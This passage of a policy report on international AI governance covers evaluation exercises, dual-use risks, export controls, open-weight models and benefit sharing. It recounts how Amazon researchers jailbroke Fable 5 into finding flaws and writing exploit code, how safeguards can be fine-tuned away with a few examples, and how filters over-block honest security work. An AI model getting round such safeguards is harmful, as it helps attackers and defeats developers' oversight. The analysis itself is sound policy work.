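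The automatic judge was a bigger problem for comparing scores. It disagreed with the human checkers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15 per cent of the Telugu and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, which the judge often accepted as safe. Since these errors made answers look safer than they were, an automatic score could hide most of the real gap between Japanese and English.

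Some disagreements came from differences in national law. One question tested whether a model would help somebody infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Canadian team, which evaluated the Cantonese answers, pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so there was nothing to infringe. Better translation would not resolve this disagreement, because the right answer depends on each country's law.

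The third exercise, on agents, had worse results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) is the full report, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* gives the main figures. The exercise used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools. The safer of the two models behaved acceptably in at most 57 per cent of the tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35 per cent. The two automatic judges disagreed with humans in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases and were usually too lenient.

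In the cyber strand of that exercise, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office changed one setting at a time. Doubling the text an agent could produce, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), led to almost no extra successes. Making the output more random reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's, so two laboratories using different settings could measure different gaps between the models. The agents also ran into bugs in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. A laboratory with better software might therefore have found the same models more capable.

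Language still affects how well newer models perform. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents in English and ten other languages, and all seven did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points. Larger models didn't have smaller gaps. *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied automatic judges for coding agents and found that GPT-4o came first in English, but Gemini came first in Arabic and Hindi.

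Passing an AI evaluation in Singapore doesn't yet mean the same as passing one in Brussels, unless the laboratories use the same questions, settings, judge and software. When the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science controlled these, repeated runs in English and Japanese gave fairly consistent results. This is a good reason to agree on methods first. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published in July, explains how to run and debug an evaluation.

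However, not every member can do the testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) compares the members' contributions. Singapore, Japan and the UK ran tests in the second exercise. The study found no record of the EU AI Office running tests in that exercise, though it did in the third. The United States isn't listed as a participant in either. None of the exercises tested whether AI systems would help with biological weapons, where a shared result would be especially valuable.

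Mutual recognition would also give developers an incentive to use the least competent laboratory, if every country had to accept every other country's results. A clumsy test for dangerous abilities makes a model look safer, because the model fails for reasons that a determined attacker would fix. The aviation authorities faced less of this risk because they had decades of experience with each other's inspectors.

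### Would common rules be better rules?

Gaps between national rules are the best argument for convergence. A developer can train a model in a country that doesn't regulate training, publish its weights there, and leave stricter countries to deal with the copies. European law covers models that reach the European market, but fining a developer doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. A common rule on training and internal use would close more of this gap than another rule about sales.

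The argument from cost is weaker than companies suggest. In 2018 the International Federation of Accountants and a business group that advises the OECD surveyed financial institutions, which estimated that differences between countries' rules cost them 5 to 10 per cent of turnover. The institutions had an interest in giving high estimates. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for frontier models. Duplicate tests are probably cheap compared with a training run, and the American state laws already spare developers with less revenue their heaviest duties. Delay may be a bigger problem, as it was for the Europeans who waited nearly four months for Bard.

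Common rules might also increase trust. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argues that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, disagrees. It prefers industry standards that emerge from practice, and warns that government licensing protects established companies and keeps new ones out. That is a serious objection to a single worldwide licence, but it hardly applies to a shared test report, which a new company could use in several countries.

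Opponents also fear losing the chance to experiment, and they can point to banking. Later versions of the Basel rules treated highly rated mortgage securities as very safe. Banks in several countries bought a lot of them and got into trouble at the same time in 2008. Nobody yet knows which AI tests predict real harm, so a single global rule could spread the same mistake everywhere. But governments learn little from experiments if nobody can compare the results. New York and California will soon have different reporting deadlines but nearly the same definition of a catastrophe, so any difference in what companies report will be easier to explain. By this argument, governments should agree on definitions and measurements first and let policies differ for a while.

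New York's retreat suggests that governments might settle on the weakest rule, and the Digital Omnibus was framed as a way to protect Europe's competitiveness. But Europe kept its frontier duties, and Washington became stricter within months of promising not to. An agreement can also set a minimum and let countries exceed it. Switzerland requires more capital of its largest banks than the Basel minimum, and the three bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. A low minimum could still do some harm if companies used it to argue against stricter rules.

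Differences in political values are harder to deal with. The Chinese and European governments want models to give different answers about the Communist Party, and agreeing on tests won't change that. Some Americans object to domestic licensing for a similar reason. Conner worries that an administration could secretly require changes to what a model tells people before allowing its release, and the James Madison Institute has a similar concern. These are good reasons to keep political content out of any common standard. Help with biological weapons, theft of model weights and agents that escape from tests are better subjects, because almost no government wants them. Even on these subjects, China and the United States could agree on a test and still refuse to believe each other's results.

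## Reducing dual-use risks

If a government believes a test result showing that a model can help somebody break into a power grid, it can limit who builds such models, who gets copies and who may use them. It can also make the grid harder to attack, which is the only one of these measures that doesn't burden the model's honest users.

### Objects, abilities and knowledge

Export officials have long called goods "dual-use" if they have both civilian and military uses, as radar does. EPC's *From Dual-Use to Omni-Use* (2025), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, argues that this division is out of date, citing consumer 3D printers that make drone parts in Ukraine. The division also fits AI badly, and the wider sense of "dual-use", which covers serious harm of any kind, works better. A gang that uses a model to lock up a hospital's computers causes serious harm without any military purpose,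 while an army that uses the same model to plan fuel deliveries isn't misusing it. But according to CFG's *Double-edged tech*, there is no multilateral consensus on whether advanced AI counts as dual-use.

Officials can count dual-use objects, such as AI chips, and can stop them at a border or confiscate them. A dual-use ability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in a program. The work is the same whether the user wants to repair a flaw or exploit it, so a developer can't remove the ability without also taking it away from defenders. Dual-use knowledge is a fact or a method, such as a cheaper way to train a model, and no government can take it back once people have learned it. A model's weights have features of both objects and abilities. They are a file, which a company can secure and a thief can steal, and anyone who copies the file gets all of the model's abilities.

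### How far models help attackers

The strongest evidence concerns cyberattacks. In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, and within two months they found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in software, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's Logan Graham, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, said that separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the security firm XBOW had confirmed a large jump in the model's ability to hack without human help.

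Epoch AI was more reserved in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. The count of 10,000 flaws isn't enough to tell, because it doesn't show how many an older model would have found in the same code.

There is less evidence on biological weapons, and it is somewhat more reassuring. A model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices and published it in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. About 5 per cent of those with access to AI models completed the main sequence of laboratory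 tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

That result covers beginners using models that are now more than a year old, and a trained biologist might gain more. Developers are already taking precautions. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that a new model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Its later Fable 5 model also restricts questions about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). This caution is reasonable because a vaccine against a new virus would take months at best, while engineers can patch a flawed program within days.

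### The nuclear regime

Many proposals for limiting these dangers borrow from the control of nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so. The central agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, which combines three promises:

- Restraint: countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. The five that had exploded one before 1967 may keep theirs, but agree to negotiate towards disarmament.
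- Access: every party has a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those that have the technology agree to help the others. The idea goes back to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953.
- Inspection: countries without weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody has diverted their nuclear material.

Countries accept inspectors partly because they get reactors and fuel in return, and they give up weapons more readily when inspectors are also watching their neighbours. The bargain has worked fairly well. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

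In 1946 the United States proposed a more ambitious plan, under which an international body would take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and refused, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz summarises. They argue that the 1968 treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have no comparable shared understanding about AI.

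Some researchers propose restricting chips the way nuclear powers restrict fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used to make nuclear bombs. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from countries that did not join.

| | Fissile material | Chips | Model weights | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
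| Scarcity | Very scarce; enrichment or a reactor needed | A few companies make the best ones, in large numbers | Scarce until somebody publishes or steals them | Scarce only while secret |
| Visibility | Large plants, and radiation that instruments detect | Large data centres are visible, single chips are not | A file | An idea |
| Copying | Impossible | Impossible without an advanced factory | Cheap and exact | By reading a paper or hiring a researcher |
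| Private ownership | Rare and tightly licensed | Normal | Normal | Nobody owns most of them |

Chips are the closest match to uranium, because nobody can copy them and a large data centre is hard to hide, but they are a looser constraint. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a possible bomb, and that figure hardly changes from year to year, while the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If a dangerous model takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train today and better methods halve that requirement each year, a treaty that limits a country to 10²⁵ operations will stop it from training the model for three years.

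The comparison with uranium fails almost completely for model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive a thief can pocket. Methods are even harder to contain. Hatz cites work by Toby Ord on the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies obtained key ideas despite wartime secrecy. Uranium also has few uses, whereas companies sell the same AI models to hundreds of millions of people, so a general ban on the dangerous material would also ban the ordinary product.

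Hatz argues that the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI is useful even where the two differ, because it can show that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would not work for AI. The nuclear bargain, in which countries accept limits in return for access, transfers to AI better than the accounting of nuclear material that enforces it.

### Where a rule could limit the risk

| Point of control | What an international rule would require | How it could fail |
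|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licences for large exports of advanced chips, and a register of big data centres | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, using more of the weaker ones |
| Training | Notice of large training runs, with tests and security along the way | A dangerous model stays below the threshold |
| Release of weights | Tests with the safeguards removed, and no publication above an agreed level of danger | One developer outside the agreement publishes anyway |
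| Users | Checks on who wants the riskiest abilities, and why | False identities, stolen accounts, political favouritism |
| Answers | Filters that independent testers have tried to get around | Jailbreaks, or filters so strict that defenders can't work |
| Targets | Warnings to exposed organisations, and help with repairs | Repairs come too late, or none exists |

Thresholds based on the computing power used in training miss some of the cheapest ways to get a dangerous model. One is distillation, in which a developer asks another developer's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Another is removing the safeguards from an existing model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that this can take just a few dozen training examples and a few minutes. Under European guidelines, someone who modifies a model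 takes on its developer's duties only if the change is significant, and removing safeguards this way uses far too little computing power to qualify.

Filters on answers have a different weakness. Any developer who uses them to look for rare misuse risks blocking far more honest requests than malicious ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter blocks 99 per cent of malicious requests and 1 per cent of honest ones. Out of a million requests, it will block 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 honest ones. About 99 per cent of the requests it blocks are therefore honest, and many of them may come from security engineers, whose work looks most like an attacker's.

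Protecting targets is the only measure in the table that still helps after a dangerous model has leaked, and it needs to become much faster. According to Anthropic, the difficulty now lies in confirming, disclosing and patching software flaws rather than finding them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, told S&P Global that existing ways of disclosing flaws and distributing patches could become "structurally inadequate". In biology, the equivalent measure is for companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and the sequences they request. Many do this voluntarily, but most countries don't require it. A shared rule would stop buyers from looking for the least careful supplier.

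### Export controls

States already control some of these points, mostly through national export laws. The United States has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a rule that would have capped chip exports country by country and covered some model weights. The Trump administration repealed it that May, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The change excluded Nvidia's most powerful chips.

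FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that well-chosen controls raise China's costs, delay its progress and give America time to deploy AI faster. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but notes that they didn't stop DeepSeek from developing highly competitive open-weight models, because developers can make up for weaker hardware with more efficient methods. Both positions are compatible with controls delaying China, and neither is evidence that controls can permanently stop a determined rival from developing competitive AI.

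Smuggling shortens the delay. Gomes describes a network that, according to the US Justice Department, used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. If they were all in one data centre and each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in under two months.

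China has begun to build its own controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licences for other open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

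The closest thing to an international system of export controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and now has 42 members. China has never been one of them. The members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods that each will control, but the arrangement isn't a treaty, and no member can veto another's exports. Changes to the lists require consensus, which has been very difficult to reach since Russia, a member, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Several Western countries have responded with matching controls on new technologies outside the arrangement.

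In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on tools for breaking into computers. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered routine work, such as sending a flaw to a colleague abroad. In 2017 the members added exemptions for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. That correction took four years, long enough for several generations of AI models to appear.

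### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Under Project Glasswing, the first 50 or so partners used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similarly capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so early access would help only if defenders used it quickly.

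Most of the first partners were American, and access abroad was uneven. The UK AI Security Institute was among the first foreign bodies to test Mythos, and in mid-April Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to give UK banks access within a week (*Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* reported that Japan's three largest banks were due to follow in May. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank had to demand access. The Next Web reported that they had learned Mythos had found flaws in systems European banks relied on every day, while no European institution could see the findings. Payment Expert (2026) wrote that the American government had intervened in Anthropic's talks with European banks because it feared such abilities would spread too widely overseas.

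On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a list that includes France, Germany, India and Japan, and describes them all as friendly to the United States. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but the agency got it only in September, after months of negotiation and an American export ban. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA received Mythos 5, not the newer 5.1, and an unnamed source said the British institute didn't have 5.1 either. NATO had joined the project by then.

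European law gave Brussels little leverage. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, found it unclear whether the AI Act would apply to a model that its developer didn't offer in the EU, even if somebody used the model to hack European systems.

### The June withdrawal

In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release such a model generally. A week later it released one such model in two versions. Fable 5 was open to the public, with filters that blocked many cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards, which the American and British governments had helped to test.

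On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everybody because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. Anthropic objected that the order gave no details of the danger, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry.

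The government had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its filters and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in its own tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report could repeat the test.

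The order's legal basis was weak. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It also treated access to a model as an export. That is doubtful, according to Harvard Law Review, because a user abroad receives only the model's answers, not its weights or code, and because the department has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover. Under China's October draft, the same access would not be an export.

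In an open letter, cybersecurity leaders organised by Alex Stamos urged the government to reverse course, Tech Policy Press reported. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing, because the government had imposed it after the launch without any agreed threshold. Commerce let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more ordinary coding than the old one. Anthropic promised the American government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

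### What a shared regime would have changed

In the spring, a shared regime could have done most for the Europeans. A bank in Frankfurt mainly needed to know about the flaws in its own software, and didn't need a model that could find flaws in everybody else's. States could agree in advance that organisations running critical systems outside the United States would receive the findings that affect them at the same time as their American counterparts, under the usual rules for confidential disclosure. This would address much of the US government's objection to sending the model abroad.

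In June, a common measure of danger would have helped more than a common licence. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria, and the Amazon report is a useful test of them:

| Criterion | Question | Probable score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take the user beyond existing tools? | Low, since weaker models could do the same |
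| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it allow? | Low, since it worked for one narrow task |
| Ease of use | How much effort turns it into an attack? | Uncertain; the prompt was simple, but the flaws were minor |
| Discoverability | How easily can others obtain it? | Probably high, since it was close to an ordinary request to fix code |

Governments need an agreed way of combining the scale's four scores before they can use it to decide when to act. An official who gave most weight to capability gain would have left Fable 5 on the market, while one who counted the number of high scores might have hesitated. Capability gain should probably come first, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to what people can already do isn't much of a threat, however easy it is to find.

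A regime could also require governments to state which threshold a model has crossed, give the developer a short time to reply, and restrict users by purpose rather than nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the June order would have shut out British government testers but not American criminals.

The United States would almost certainly have insisted on an exemption for national security, and then none of this would have bound it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the question of who may use frontier models as already moving out of open politics and into national security. Still, a government would find it harder to use an exemption it has to justify to its allies than to send a secret letter on a Friday afternoon. After the episode, Anthropic made promises to one government, although it hoped they might become a template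 for global coordination.

### Open-weight models

The US government could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented, but it could not have done this with a model whose weights were already on thousands of private machines. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of such models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

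The main argument for restricting the publication of models is that it can't be reversed. A company that discovers a jailbreak in a hosted model can add a filter, as Anthropic did within weeks, and it can watch for misuse and close accounts. It can't do any of this for a downloaded copy, whose owner can train the safeguards away. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects security officials to extend this argument to other models, since people can also jailbreak a model they pay for or distil it through its public interface. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore decide how much risk is too much, because without a limit it would justify restricting every model.

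Supporters of open weights reply that restrictions often move the danger somewhere less visible. Gomes cites research that found public cloud services based in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips used for AI. For much of the world, downloading a model is the most practical way to have one that no foreign company can switch off, and losing access that way is a reasonable concern after the June order. Whether poorer countries are owed such access is a question of fairness as well as safety. Gomes expects people who lose legal access to turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips and unsupervised providers.

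Gomes also points out that closed models have the same weakness. In one experiment, researchers removed a closed OpenAI model's safeguards by training it on ten examples through the company's own service, for less than 20 cents. This is a good reason to regulate customised versions of closed models, but open models are still harder to control, because OpenAI can inspect the training examples or withdraw the service, while the publisher of an open model can do neither.

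Both sides of the debate over open-weight models have commercial interests. Companies that sell access to closed models gain if the law restricts free ones. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* mentions that Nvidia led a letter supporting open weights, and Nvidia sells the chips on which people run these models.

Current and proposed rules mostly do not cover open-weight models. The unpublished American framework excludes open-source models, according to Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. China's draft exempts technology that is already public, and Wassenaar's lists have a similar exemption. Regulation in the United States also faces a constitutional difficulty. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these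 models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licence.

Just Security has published a proposal to judge models one at a time, because general export controls would make developers check every user, and the models would no longer be open. Under an international version, a developer would test each model with its safeguards removed and compare it with what people can already download. If the model added little to an attacker's abilities, the developer could publish it at once. If it was much better at finding software flaws, the developer would wait while defenders used it to fix them, as in Glasswing. If it gave real help with biological weapons, the developer would not publish it, because no wait would be long enough.

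Such a rule would need the participation of China, whose companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models, because a single developer that refused to wait would defeat the purpose of the others waiting. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds scattered signs that the major powers are starting to agree on the most catastrophic dangers. Biological weapons are the best place to start, because the US and China have already renounced them by treaty and very few open-weight models would have to be withheld. Agreement on hacking will be harder, because both governments do it themselves.

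## Distributing the benefits fairly

Most countries have no frontier AI developer to restrain. If an agreement only restricted dangerous AI abilities, these countries would have to sign it, carry out customs checks and perhaps accept inspections, and would get little they could use. An agreement could offer them access to AI in return, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with peaceful nuclear technology, but its parties would first have to agree on what to share and who deserves it.

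### What countries could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), published by the British research centre GovAI, sorts the proposals into three groups: sharing resources such as computing power, widening access to AI systems, and transferring part of the income from AI. Skills and a say in decisions should be listed separately, because a provider can't withdraw them as easily.

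| What a country receives | Example | If the provider changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models | Cheap accounts for schools and clinics | Access ends the same day, unless the country has downloaded the weights |
| Computing power | Chips in a national data centre, or hours in a foreign one | The chips keep working but age; the foreign hours end |
| Skills and institutions | Trained engineers, a testing laboratory | The skills remain, though the engineers may emigrate |
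| Income | A share of profits, paid into a fund | Payments stop |
| A say in decisions | A vote on standards | The vote remains, but the provider can ignore the result |

GovAI also identifies three motives for sharing: economic development, technological self-determination for poorer countries, and the provider's own foreign policy. Different rows of the table serve different motives. Cheap access to models probably helps development most in the short run, while self-determination requires computing power and skills. A provider that wants influence will prefer benefits it can withdraw, which a cautious recipient should want least.

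### Four principles of fairness

Suppose a fund has 100 million hours of chip time a year to divide among three imaginary countries.

- Alba has 60 million people, of whom 45 million can't afford any AI service. It paid 5 per cent of the fund's costs.
- Brava has 30 million people, 15 million of them without access. It paid 25 per cent, and gave up a risky model at a loss of $100 million.
- Corda has 10 million people, who all have access. It paid 70 per cent, and gave up a much more dangerous model at a loss of $900 million.

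| Principle | Alba | Brava | Corda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per country | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Equal shares per person | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Need (people without access) | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Contribution (money paid in) | 5 | 25 | 70 |
| Compensation for accepting limits | 0 | 10 | 90 |

Alba gets three quarters of the hours under one principle and none under another, and people can reach either answer in good faith. Even "equal" has two meanings, and Corda gets more than three times as many hours under the first as under the second.

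The moral case for distributing benefits by need is the strongest, since an hour of chip time is worth more to people who have none. But an agreement based on need alone would give Corda no reason to cancel its model. Compensating Corda for cancelling would give it a reason, and would also encourage any country that wants a larger share to start something dangerous and offer to stop. In 1994 North Korea obtained fuel oil and a promise of two reactors by freezing its plutonium programme, while neighbours that had never started one got no such deal.

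A workable agreement would probably use different principles for different goods. It could allocate training and basic access by need, give each country one vote, and reserve compensation for countries that make concessions inspectors can observe. Negotiators who only write "equitable" into the text postpone the dispute over what it means until the benefits have to be divided.

### How uneven access is now

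Countries differ most in computing power. The United States and China have about nine tenths of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers. Commercial cloud services are far less concentrated by number of sites. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found 49 cloud regions (clusters of data centres) with AI chips in China and the United States, and 52 everywhere else. They call countries whose chips are good enough to train models the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to running trained models the "Compute South", and the rest, by far the largest group, "Compute Deserts". The count leaves out university and government machines, which some of the "Compute Deserts" have.

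Model development is also concentrated. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and 3 from European ones.

People's use of AI varies less. Microsoft estimated that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in the "Global South". The gap had widened slightly in six months, from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. These estimates are rough because they are based on Microsoft's own usage data, with adjustments. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 64 per cent, compared with about 28 per cent in the United States, so a country can lead in use without leading in research.

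Prices help to explain this. By one estimate that Gomes cites, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Training costs have fallen much less, and even a free model can be expensive to run. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) puts its size at 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, the parameters would take up the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which cost about $600,000 at $30,000 apiece. A ministry could afford that, but a rural clinic would still have to rent access.

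Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, doubt that closing these gaps is the right aim. They criticise the UN's assumption that more access to AI is good in itself, and ask who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads and whether it works in development projects at all. Their criticism is a good reason to pay for results, such as fewer missed diagnoses, rather than for the number of accounts opened. It is a weaker reason for withholding access, because the people who would use an AI service should have a say in whether it is worth having.

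### The UN fund and shared computing centres

The simplest proposal is a fund that governments, companies and charities pay into and poorer countries draw from. A UN advisory body on AI suggested one in 2024. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, later proposed raising an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, and at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he gave $3 billion as the target. Contributions would be voluntary. In its statement to the Geneva dialogue in July, South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, was still asking for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress". Since then, no donor appears to have announced a contribution close to the target.

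A fund of $3 billion is large for a UN programme but small compared with what companies spend on AI. The four largest American cloud and AI companies planned to spend more than $600 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, or more than $3 billion every two days. If the fund were divided equally among the 134 developing countries of the G77, each would get about $22 million, enough to buy roughly 750 advanced chips, with nothing left for a building to house them. The fund would do more by paying for teachers, local-language data and testing laboratories, or by buying chips for several countries to share.

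A shared computing centre works like a shared telescope. Members pay for the machines, researchers apply for time, and a panel picks the best projects, whose teams then connect remotely. A centre with 1,000 chips in use 70 per cent of the time would provide about 6.1 million chip-hours a year. A university that wants to adapt an open-weight model to Kiswahili might need 64 chips for two weeks, or 21,504 chip-hours. The centre could support about 285 such projects a year, but it could not train a frontier model.

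The panel's rules determine which principle of fairness applies. CERN, the European physics laboratory, charges its members according to national income. Europe's joint supercomputing programme gives host countries computing time in proportion to what they paid. India has built a national version, which buys access to more than 38,000 chips from private companies and rents it to researchers and start-ups for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. An international centre would also need a host that the chip-exporting countries trusted, and its members would have to agree which nationalities could log in.

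### The Windfall Clause

A fund that depends on annual generosity may run dry just as AI becomes very profitable. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A company would sign a binding contract now, while enormous profits are unlikely, to give away part of them if they ever arrive. The obligation would rise with profits as a share of world output, in brackets like those of an income tax. The report gives these rates as an illustration, and the last column applies them to a company whose profits equal 2 per cent of world output:

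| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Rate | Owed, as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 |
| **Total** | | **0.209%** |

If the world economy produces $120 trillion a year, the company would make $2.4 trillion in profit and owe 10.45 per cent of it, or about $251 billion. That is more than rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. Shared equally among everyone on Earth, it would come to about $30 each. If it all went to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, each would get over $300, so the choice of principle matters here too.

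O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing costs a company little, because the obligation will probably never apply, and that it brings goodwill immediately. Signing might also help a company avoid harsher treatment by governments later. Alphabet, Google's parent company, passed the first threshold in 2025, when it made a profit of about $132 billion, slightly more than 0.1 per cent of world output. Had it signed, it would have owed around $150 million, mostly on profits from advertising. No leading developer, including Alphabet, is known to have signed.

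The clause also depends on where the money from AI ends up. A developer that spends all its revenue on the next training run has no profits to share, and a group of companies can move profits to a subsidiary that hasn't signed. If competition keeps prices low, there may be no windfall to tax. Customers would then receive most of the gains, which spreads the benefits but favours people who already have electricity, an internet connection and something to sell.

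### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has moved faster than the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

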